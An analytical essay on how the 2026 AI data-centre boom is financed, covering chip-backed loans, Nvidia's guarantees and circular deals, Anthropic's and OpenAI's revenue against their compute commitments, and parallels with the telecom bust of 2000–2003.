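A hypothetical example shows how much the rate of depreciation matters. A neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and borrows $700 million at 9%, which it repays over five years in equal yearly payments of about $180 million. The chips lose 25% of their remaining value each year in one case and 45% in the other.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips losing 25% a year | Chips losing 45% a year |
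|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $583 million | $750 million | $550 million |
| 2 | $456 million | $563 million | $303 million |
| 3 | $317 million | $422 million | $166 million |
| 4 | $165 million | $316 million | $92 million |
| 5 | $0 | $237 million | $50 million |

If the chips lose value at the slower rate, they are always worth more than the loan. At the faster rate, the loan exceeds their value before the end of the first year, and still exceeds it by about $150 million after the third. The neocloud can keep paying its lenders throughout if its customer keeps paying. The shortfall becomes a loss for the lenders only if that income stops and they have to sell the chips.

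The size of the first loan also matters. If the neocloud borrowed $900 million at the same rate, after two years it would owe slightly more than the chips were worth, even with the slower loss in value. Lenders agreed to finance up to 90% of the equipment under CoreWeave's March loan, but they valued Meta's promise to pay far more than they valued the chips.

Now suppose the customer's contract ends after three years, as under the August loan. The neocloud still owes $317 million and must earn at least $180 million a year from used chips for two more years. Two of CoreWeave's older loans set a target for expected cash from customers of 1.4 times the loan payments. With that margin, cash could fall by about 29% on renewal before the neocloud missed a payment. The rent could fall only by a smaller percentage, because electricity and staff would cost the same even if the customer paid less.

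### When the chipmaker guarantees the value

A chipmaker can make such a loan safer by guaranteeing the chips' residual value. In the example, it might promise the lenders that the chips will be worth at least $400 million after three years. If they turned out to be worth $166 million, the chipmaker would owe up to $234 million, and the lenders would recover their $317 million in full. With that guarantee, the lenders could accept a lower interest rate or lend to a neocloud they would otherwise have turned away, and the chipmaker would sell more chips.

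The Fed's concern about strong companies backing weaker borrowers also applies to chipmakers, and its $3 trillion count includes the commitments of Nvidia and Broadcom. A guarantee on chips is more complicated because the guarantor partly controls how quickly they become obsolete. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Each better product slightly lowers the value of older ones, including any whose price Nvidia has promised to support.

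Nvidia's guarantees had a maximum value of $118 billion on 25 October 2026, the end of its latest quarter. Up to $105 billion of that was for OpenAI data centres, and Nvidia had not yet paid anything under the guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The largest part therefore concerns rent rather than the resale value of chips.

Nvidia made that promise in August. It supports the leases on a planned campus in Ohio where SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will provide 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI. The guarantee lasts 20 years. Nvidia's exposure starts small because the guarantee takes effect only as the buildings go up. Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, notes that the exposure shrinks as the rent is paid.

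The $105 billion overstates what the promise is worth today. If it covered 20 equal years of rent, it would come to $5.25 billion a year, with a present value of about $65 billion at a 5% discount rate. Nvidia would have to pay the full amount only if OpenAI paid nothing and nobody else wanted the campus.

Nvidia has a clear reason to take the risk. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computers for 4.25 gigawatts would cost roughly $120 billion, and much of that could go to Nvidia. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia would stay selective about such support, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). But a single deal makes up almost 90% of the guaranteed total.

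Shilov puts Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion in the headline, and at $540 billion when promises to customers are added to those to suppliers. The $150 billion gap is close to the $147 billion total of Nvidia's guarantees ($118 billion) and the cloud spending it had committed to by the summer ($29 billion, by Hudson Labs' count). If those two items explain the gap, the $390 billion is mostly what Nvidia owes for components, manufacturing and similar supplies.

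Nvidia can afford large losses. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, twice as much as a year earlier and roughly equal to the maximum it could owe on all its guarantees. But $107.6 billion of that revenue came from data centres, so sales are a much less reassuring measure in a slump.

### Money that goes round

Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are one of the clearest cases of circular financing, in which a supplier financially supports its customers. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, either directly or inside servers from other manufacturers. Nvidia also rents computing from CoreWeave, and in September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. That order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

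Borrowing lets CoreWeave buy more equipment with the money Nvidia invests. Suppose Nvidia invests $2 billion and lenders provide 70% of the cost of equipment. CoreWeave can then borrow about $4.7 billion and buy about $6.7 billion of equipment. If three quarters of that goes on Nvidia's products, Nvidia receives $5 billion in sales. If it keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, it earns $3.5 billion and makes a profit overall even if its CoreWeave shares become worthless.

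Critics say such deals make demand look stronger than it is. An investor who sees Nvidia's sales rise may conclude that customers are eager to buy, when some could buy only with Nvidia's help. Investors then value Nvidia more highly, which lets it support more customers.

This criticism is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else and its help mainly decides which customer gets them. In a glut, its help creates sales that would not otherwise have happened. The CoreWeave investment is also small relative to Nvidia's business. Even the $5 billion of sales in the example would be less than 5% of one quarter's data-centre revenue. The criticism is stronger for the Ohio guarantee, which could lead to sales about as large as a whole quarter's.

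Supporters of these deals note that makers of aircraft, cars and farm machinery have long lent money to their buyers. A supplier knows the equipment better than a bank does and may be able to find another user for it. A rich supplier can also absorb losses, as the Fed noted. But telecom equipment makers financed their customers in the 1990s, with much worse results.

CoreWeave has real demand from companies such as Meta, which use its computing and pay for it with money from their other businesses. Demand from AI developers depends on whether their revenue or investors can keep covering the bills. Nvidia's support doesn't make the final demand fake, but it lets neoclouds build before it is clear whether those developers can keep paying.

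The more serious criticism is that losses could coincide. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in neoclouds would lose value and lenders could call on its guarantees, while it would still owe suppliers for parts it had ordered. A bank that lends to CoreWeave and relies on Nvidia's support has therefore spread its risk less widely than if the two companies' fortunes were unrelated.

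Customers have also begun to finance CoreWeave. On 7 December it announced a $3 billion sale of shares, with rights to buy more, to the trading firm Jane Street, which had signed a $6 billion contract for computing in April. The money helps CoreWeave build, but CoreWeave could now lose both a customer and a source of capital if one company has a dispute with it or changes its plans.

### Signs of strain

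Weaker neoclouds have had more trouble raising money than CoreWeave. ZanKore, which has a project in Indonesia, arranged a $3.1 billion loan in September 2026. The banks that underwrote it had promised the money and planned to sell most of the loan to other lenders, but missed their October target, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This leaves the banks with more of the risk than they wanted and less able to lend to the next project, though it is not a default.

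Nvidia had offered to support ZanKore through a contract for its unsold capacity, but the two sides had not finalised the terms. Nscale, a British neocloud, was due to receive $1 billion from Nvidia around 16 November, but by 5 December Cape Fear Advisors had found no confirmation that the money had arrived.

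## Whether AI companies' revenue can carry the debt

Bonds, leases, special-purpose vehicles and chip loans differ in who owes the money, but in the long run all the lenders depend on what customers pay for AI. Oracle and CoreWeave rely on computing contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Meta to pay their landlords and lenders. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could pay their bondholders from retail and advertising for years, but they would have little reason to keep borrowing at the pace of 2026 if their data centres earned nothing.

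Van Nieuwerburgh points out that even the hyperscalers rely on a fairly small number of AI developers and business clients. Two of the largest developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The contracts get shorter and weaker closer to the customer. A construction loan may depend on a fifteen-year lease, which depends on a five-year contract with an AI developer, which in turn depends on businesses that pay only for what they use. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before it first sells shares to the US public.) In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered, but it has promised its suppliers about $895 billion.

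### Anthropic's sales and its commitments

In an updated prospectus dated 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing bought under short-term deals, which costs much more than under its multi-year contracts. The operating loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic would have made about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes whose value had risen with Anthropic's own.

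About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. About $213.8 billion is less firm because Anthropic can cancel the arrangements or they start only if certain conditions are met. Contracts without a fixed dollar amount could add $150 billion to $175 billion to the total.

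Anthropic's computing bill for the next twelve months is $69.8 billion, about equal to its revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The company also has to pay staff and other costs, so it needs to keep growing. In the second quarter its revenue was a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To keep that ratio, it would need about $145 billion of revenue over the next twelve months, which means growing by about a third every quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030 its commitments average about $116 billion a year, which would require about $240 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio.

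Anthropic needs much less than this to stay solvent. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). If its revenue never grew again and its costs other than computing stayed at about $20 billion a year, as in the second quarter, its shortfall would be about $22 billion in the first year and $68 billion in each later year. Its money would then last until about the autumn of 2030. If revenue halved immediately, the money would last until the middle of 2029. Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders therefore have little reason to expect missed payments in 2027.

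Anthropic is replacing its short-term computing contracts with long-term ones. These are cheaper, but some require it to pay for computing even if it doesn't use it. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion of rent over five years for computing in its own data centres, which partners will set up and manage. It has also signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX has itself leased AI chips for up to $51.3 billion, so the lenders who financed those chips may partly depend on Anthropic's customers too. The long-term contracts will raise Anthropic's profits if demand keeps growing and deepen its losses if demand falls.

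Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, shareholder and customer of Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS warned that borrowers in such circular deals might pledge the same asset more than once.

### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI is growing about as fast from quarter to quarter, but it is much further from covering its costs. Most of the OpenAI figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

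| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Growth since a year earlier | About twelvefold | Almost threefold |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which adds that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

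OpenAI's costs for the quarter, calculated as revenue plus adjusted loss, were about $20.9 billion. Customers paid for slightly less than half of that, and the rest had to come from investors or lenders. Its margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, but costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by only $3.3 billion. OpenAI can't become profitable if each extra dollar of revenue keeps adding more than a dollar of costs.

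OpenAI has not published a detailed schedule of commitments like Anthropic's. Its reported contract with Oracle alone averages about $60 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion at the end of September. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, put its total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That figure is a year old, so it is only a rough guide to OpenAI's current commitments.

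Even the $50 billion disappointed some investors, because it was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given them a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). For now, OpenAI can meet its commitments only if investors keep believing that its revenue will grow very quickly. If they stopped, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings it leased for OpenAI, and Nvidia might have to pay under its guarantee for the campus in Ohio.

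### What one campus has to earn

The revenue a data centre needs depends on its cost and how long its parts last. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion. The table below uses his prices, the middle of his range for borrowing, and an interest rate close to that on the bonds for Meta's Hyperion. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
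| Interest | 75% of the cost borrowed at 6.5% | $400 million |
| Depreciation of computers | $5.6 billion spread over 5 years | $1,120 million |
| Depreciation of building and power connection | $2.6 billion spread over 20 years | $130 million |
| Electricity | 200 megawatts all year at $80 per megawatt-hour | $140 million |
| Other running costs | Staff, repairs, insurance and taxes | $160 million |
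| Total | | $1,950 million |

The owner therefore needs about $1.95 billion a year, or 24% of the construction cost, to break even. Changing one assumption at a time shows which affects that figure most.

| Changed assumption | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $1.95 billion |
| Computers last 6 years | $1.76 billion |
| Computers last 3 years | $2.70 billion |
| Interest rate of 9% | $2.10 billion |
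| Electricity costs twice as much | $2.09 billion |
| Building lasts only 10 years | $2.08 billion |

How long the computers last matters far more than the interest rate. If they last three years instead of five, the owner needs $750 million more a year, about five times the effect of raising the interest rate to 9%. Unrented space matters almost as much. An owner who can rent out only 70% of the campus has to charge about 40% more for that part to cover the same costs.

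By a rough estimate, a fully rented campus like this can probably cover its costs at recent chip rental prices. It holds about 100,000 chips if 70% of its power goes to racks of the kind Van Nieuwerburgh describes. To bring in $1.95 billion, the owner would have to rent out every chip around the clock for about $2.20 an hour. That is close to the H100's price at specialist providers in late 2025, and newer chips usually rent for more. If the chips lasted only three years, the owner would need about $3.05 an hour, which would be much harder to get.

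Lenders can get their money back even if the owner loses some of its own. If the borrower repays the debt on the computers over five years and the debt on the building and power connection over twenty, its loan payments would start at about $1.19 billion a year. Running costs would bring the total to $1.49 billion. Revenue could fall almost a quarter below the $1.95 billion before the borrower missed a payment.

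Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate that US developers have 36 gigawatts of data centres under construction, equivalent to 180 of these campuses. At the same cost, their owners would need about $350 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year, and can't spend all of it on computing. They don't have to fill all 36 gigawatts, because some of the buildings are for ordinary cloud services and companies such as Google and Meta will use others for their own products. But AI revenue has to be several times what it was in 2026 by the time most of these buildings open.

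### Reasons to expect enough revenue

Revenue would reach that level fairly soon if it kept growing at close to its recent pace. Even if the two developers grew by only 15% a quarter, less than a third of their latest rate, their combined annual revenue would rise from $108 billion to about $330 billion in two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. He also notes that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

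Data centres are also full. Oracle and CoreWeave have told investors that there is a shortage, and Anthropic's spending supports this. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity even though doing so hurt its results just before it sold shares.

The cost of serving customers has fallen quickly relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was fourteen times higher than a year earlier, while Kahn reports that the cost of answering customers' requests rose by only 135%, to $2.4 billion. By these figures, the cost fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Changes in prices and the mix of products also affect this ratio, but a drop this large would be hard to explain unless the computing for each task had become much cheaper. Anthropic can pass some of the saving on to customers, who may then use AI for work that was too expensive before.

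Anthropic spent far more, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the same six months. It could in principle cut this spending to help it survive a slump, but the savings would be limited because it would still owe its suppliers for capacity under take-or-pay contracts.

Cheaper tasks are less clearly good for lenders than for AI companies. If each task needs half as much computing, customers have to run twice as many to keep the same data centres busy. Their use has grown by more than that in 2026, but repaying a loan on a data centre depends on the growth continuing for many years.

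### Reasons to expect a shortfall

AI companies have already begun to compete on price. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but would have risen by about $6.0 billion without contract discounts and lower prices on new models. The effect is still small, but OpenAI regained some momentum in the same quarter partly through what Dina calls "aggressive price cuts". If both companies keep cutting prices to win each other's customers, their revenue can grow slowly even while usage grows quickly, and the rent on their data centres won't fall with their prices.

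Power shortages most directly threaten construction loans. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing a grid connection and permits can take years, and Oracle's New Mexico campus has already had trouble with a gas pipeline. On the example campus, a year's delay would cost about $400 million in interest. If the computers had already arrived, the owner would also lose about a fifth of their useful life. Delays could, however, help lenders to finished data centres, because a shortage of new buildings keeps rents high.

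The hardest thing to judge is whether AI earns enough for the businesses that buy it. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes one scenario, a "demand bottleneck", in which the technology keeps working but there is too little demand to justify more capacity. The best evidence against this is that customers who could leave at short notice have kept increasing their usage, which suggests they find AI useful. But many businesses are still experimenting, and a company may spend freely on a trial and then cut back once it knows which uses are profitable. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth to slow over time.

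Stock investors have been unsure too. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, which investment manager Will Hobbs considered too high, citing unknowns about "moats, size of market and more besides" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). (A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors.) Five days after trading began, the shares fell below the $83 that buyers had paid in the offering (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). A lower share price makes covering a shortfall by selling shares more expensive for an AI company, though it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's customers are happy.

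### Why rivals may build too much

The companies that know most about AI are spending enormous amounts on it, which could be a sign that they expect enormous profits. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use this idea to estimate the size of a possible productivity boom. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with the spending. That claim seems too strong, because the companies' older businesses are so profitable. Investment may also overstate expected profits, because companies in a race may spend more than they jointly expect to earn back.

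In *The AI investment race*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions, with most of the revenue going to the winners. In the model, a company that invests more improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances. It has no reason to care about their loss, so the companies together invest more than the technology justifies.

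A much simpler example than his model shows how this works. Four companies expect to split a $100 billion market in proportion to how much each invests. If each invests $15 billion, each receives $25 billion and makes $10 billion in profit. One company then raises its investment to $20 billion. Its share rises to almost 31% and its profit to $10.8 billion, while its rivals' profits fall to about $8 billion each. The rivals respond by investing more too. They all stop when each has invested almost $19 billion, because none can then increase its profit by spending more. Total investment has risen from $60 billion to $75 billion and total profit has fallen from $40 billion to $25 billion, although the market is no larger. If the market turned out to be worth only $70 billion, the four would lose $5 billion between them.

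BIS economists reached a similar result in their annual report. As competition pushes up spending, the industry's total payoff minus its investment shrinks and could become negative, according to Fortune (2026).

Rungcharoenkitkul's model also includes debt. AI chips have few other uses, so companies that have to sell them in a bust get low prices, and the more they have borrowed, the more they lose. Companies in the model also invest before they know how much revenue AI will bring in, to get ahead of rivals, which makes a bust more likely. Because some of the companies own stakes in each other, the failure of one can spread to others, especially if a few companies are at the centre of most of the deals.

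Using company accounts and published deals, he estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. If the companies invest $760 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, about $250 billion of that would be excessive. The ratio rises to about three where customers buy little more when prices fall. New capacity then mostly takes business from rivals, and about $500 billion of the $760 billion would be excessive. Even with this much overbuilding, data centres can be full if their owners charge low enough prices, but they may then earn too little to repay their debt.

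The range is wide because so much depends on how customers respond to lower prices, which is hard to measure in such a new market. Anthropic's usage grew more than enough to offset its price cuts, but its models also improved during the quarter, so lower prices may explain only part of the increase.

Rungcharoenkitkul's model can't determine how productive AI will be, but he finds that the boom can last only if productivity is strong. He calls demand "clearly vast", according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. Power shortages may limit some of the excess, since companies can't run chips in new buildings until utilities connect them.

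His assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue is plausible but unproven. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue only in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has since cut prices to win customers back. If customers keep switching this easily, there may be no lasting dominant position to win. Companies could still overbuild trying to win one, and their lenders would then depend for repayment on a market where nobody can charge much more than the service costs to provide.

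## The telecom boom as a precedent

If AI developers end up with no lasting advantage over each other, they will be in much the same position as telecom companies 25 years ago, whose fibre-optic lines carried data about equally well. Too many companies built networks on the same routes, and prices fell until many could not repay their lenders.

The Federal Reserve's November report compares the data-centre buildout with the telecom boom. Fed staff think the buildout may soon outpace it, 樊 reports. They base this on the cash that companies spend on capital investment, according to the Chinese news report *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (财联社, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements also sees a resemblance to earlier booms. Fortune lists the canals of the 1830s and British railways of the 1840s alongside the dot-com crash. The technology worked in all three cases, but investors put in more money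 than it could earn back.

### Who laid the fibre, and with whose money

In 1996 Congress opened local telephone markets to competition, just as the internet was becoming popular. Qwest, Level 3, Global Crossing and Williams Communications laid fibre-optic cables, whose glass strands carry data as pulses of light, across the country and under the oceans. WorldCom, which had grown by taking over dozens of rivals, expanded its network too. Smaller companies such as Winstar and XO tried to win business customers from the old local monopolies.

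Van Nieuwerburgh puts US telecom and fibre investment at an average of 0.8% of GDP a year between 1996 and 2003, or about $630 billion in total. Telecom companies worldwide raised much more than that, partly for takeovers and mobile licences. The Financial Times reported in September 2001 that since 1996 groups of banks had lent them about $890 billion in syndicated loans. Bond investors had lent another $415 billion, and the companies had raised $500 billion from shareholders and private equity.

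Many of these investors relied on a bad statistic. WorldCom executives and the US Commerce Department said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean about 2,000-fold growth in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year, or growing eightfold in three years. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single optical fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground.

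The research firm TeleGeography estimated that by late 2002 only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. This figure overstates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to the cable, so it made sense to lay extra. But several companies had laid spare fibre along the same routes, and any of them could cheaply switch on more strands if prices rose.

### Loans from the equipment makers

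*The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, names Lucent, Nortel and Cisco as equipment makers that lent to their own customers. In 2000 Lucent's loan commitments and guarantees came to about $8.1 billion, Nortel's to $3.1 billion and Cisco's to $2.4 billion.

Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, mostly to buy and install Lucent's equipment. Lucent could report the equipment as sales, but repayment depended on Winstar finding enough customers. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Another telecom company, IDT, bought most of Winstar's operating assets that December for $42.5 million.

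Falling sales hurt Lucent more than bad loans did. Its revenue fell from about $34 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002 because customers who could no longer borrow stopped buying. Its shares fell from a peak of $84 to less than $1.

Lucent's $8.1 billion was about a quarter of its yearly revenue. Nvidia's guarantees, which total at most $118 billion, are also about a quarter of its yearly revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, and its largest guarantee covers twenty years of rent, so the guarantees put it in less danger. But if its revenue fell as far as Lucent's did, it would drop from about $460 billion a year to $170 billion. The ECB warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to judge, which was also a problem in the telecom boom. Qwest, for example, sold network capacity to other carriers while buying similar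 capacity from them, and recorded the sales as revenue.

### The defaults of 2000 to 2003

The weaker companies failed first. ICG Communications, a local phone company, went bankrupt in November 2000, and Winstar and the fibre company 360networks followed in 2001. Many had planned to borrow more to finish their networks. When investors stopped lending, these companies ran out of cash, even though internet traffic was still growing.

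Larger companies failed in 2002. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January with about $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. It had committed accounting fraud, which investigators put at about $11 billion. Its bonds had kept an investment-grade rating until May, about ten weeks before it filed.

Edward Altman of New York University counted $63.6 billion of defaults on US high-yield bonds in 2001 and $96.9 billion in 2002. Telecom and cable companies accounted for more than half of the 2002 total. The bonds traded at an average of about 25 cents on the dollar soon after default, so investors had lost roughly $120 billion on defaulted bonds across all industries.

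Some investors who waited did better. Under the plan a court approved in 2003, most WorldCom bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares. The old shareholders, whose stake had been worth about $180 billion at its peak, got nothing. Global Crossing left bankruptcy in December 2003, after a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of it.

### Why the banks survived

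US commercial banks earned about $90 billion in 2002, a record at the time. Eleven US banks failed that year, all fairly small, compared with 157 in 2010.

Banks had lent telecom companies a lot, but on safer terms than bondholders had. They often had first claim on the borrower's assets, and they shared each large loan among many lenders. WorldCom had drawn about $2.65 billion from its main bank credit line, less than a tenth of its total debt. The banks that had helped sell its bonds lost more from investors' lawsuits, paying most of a roughly $6 billion settlement.

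The bondholders and shareholders were mostly pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and individuals, who had generally not borrowed to invest. Suppose a pension fund has 2% of its assets in telecom bonds and recovers a quarter of that money. It loses 1.5% of its assets, which hurts its members but doesn't make anyone else fail. If an investment bank with $30 of assets for every dollar of its owners' money loses the same 1.5%, almost half of the owners' money is gone. Its lenders may then refuse to renew their loans, forcing it to sell assets or collapse.

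An investment bust turns into a financial crisis when losses leave lenders unable or unwilling to lend even to healthy borrowers. This happened in 2008 but not in 2002, when sound companies and homebuyers could still get loans and house prices were rising. The Fed also cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% between January 2001 and June 2003. It would have less freedom to cut rates if a bust came while inflation was high, as it was in 2026.

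The economy still suffered. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) describes the 2001 recession as the mildest since the Second World War, but Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed more after the dot-com boom than after any other investment boom they studied. Both can be true. The US economy had been growing by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so a fall to about 1% was a large slowdown even though the economy barely shrank.

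Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, estimates that if an AI crash cut share values by $10 trillion, spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP, because people spend about two cents less for each dollar they lose in shares. They cut spending by two or three times as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose, so the reduction would be $300 billion to $400 billion if half of the loss were in housing, as in 2008. These estimates exclude the effect of a halt in data-centre construction, which could be large. Bivens also thinks the AI boom's financing is less fragile than the housing bubble's was.

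### How big the AI boom is by comparison

Van Nieuwerburgh has published two sets of figures for yearly investment as a share of US GDP. The figures for earlier booms in the right-hand column come from 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese report on Van Nieuwerburgh's revised paper.

| Boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
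| Interstate highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI, projected for 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The estimate for electrification halved in six months, so the historical figures depend heavily on which years and kinds of spending he counts. In both versions, AI investment as a share of the economy is more than three times what telecom investment was.

The AI figures are projections. Van Nieuwerburgh calculated the 2.8% by assuming that developers would add 200 gigawatts of US capacity at $8.2 billion per 200 megawatts, with the cost spread over eight years, and that GDP would grow by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. In the September draft, he assumed that developers would finish 183 gigawatts by 2032 and would also be spending on another 118 gigawatts due later. Total projected spending rose from $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion.

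Faster economic growth would not change the comparison much. If AI raised real growth to 4% a year, the 3.63% would fall only to about 3%, according to 许. Whether developers build everything they have planned matters far more. On the March assumptions, they would need to build only about 57 gigawatts for AI to match telecom's 0.8%, and they already had 36 gigawatts under construction.

Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares investment in the peak years of each boom. Telecom investment reached 1.2% of GDP in 2000. Hyperscalers' capital spending was 1.4% of GDP in 2025, and analysts expect it to be about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. These figures somewhat overstate the US boom, because the companies spend part of the money abroad. Even 3% would be less than half the housing boom's peak of 6.6% in 2005.

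Aldasoro and colleagues, by contrast, found that the AI boom was half the size of the dot-com boom. They compared the increase in spending on data centres and chip factories up to the middle of 2025 with the 1990s increase in all business spending on computers, communications equipment and software. That broader total makes the AI boom look small, and they wrote before most of the 2026 spending. They also found that Japan's property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. The dot-com boom was one of the smaller ones in their study, so size alone is a poor guide to how much damage a bust will do.

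### What is different this time

| Measure | Telecom boom | AI data centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' profits | Many new carriers had never made a profit | Hyperscalers are very profitable, but CoreWeave and OpenAI lose money |
| Leverage | High at most new carriers | Low at most hyperscalers, about 90% at Meta's Hyperion |
| Supplier finance | Lucent, about a quarter of yearly revenue | Nvidia, about a quarter of yearly revenue |
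| Use of capacity | 2.7% of fibre in late 2002 | Close to full at Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Life of the asset | Decades for fibre | About five years for chips |

AI companies compare most favourably with telecom companies in how much of their capacity is used. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, close to the growth that telecom executives wrongly claimed for internet traffic. But the 2.7% figure for telecom networks dates from after the crash, when the networks were finished and many of their owners were bankrupt. A fair comparison will have to wait until 2028 or 2029, when the data centres now under construction have opened.

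The short life of chips makes AI a riskier investment than fibre. Fibre that nobody needed in 2002 could still carry video in 2012, although the profit often went to whoever had bought the network cheaply out of bankruptcy. A chip loses most of its value if it sits idle for five years. Only the buildings and power connections of an AI campus would last long enough to benefit from a late recovery. The one advantage for lenders is that a glut of chips should end sooner, because owners can stop replacing old ones.

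### Profitable borrowers and the rest

John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said in August that companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing and that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now", according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Unlike Alphabet, which has advertising income, Global Crossing had no other business to fall back on during the telecom boom.

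Hyperscalers' cash flow covers less of their construction than it used to. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A November paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that data-centre builders rely more on debt, while chipmakers still pay for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

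Steady income didn't protect every telecom company either. France Télécom, the former state monopoly, had millions of paying customers but owed almost €70 billion by the end of 2002, after buying mobile licences and the British operator Orange. The French government had to promise it €9 billion of support. Oracle is the closest of the hyperscalers to that position, but they would all have to borrow far more relative to their profits to reach it.

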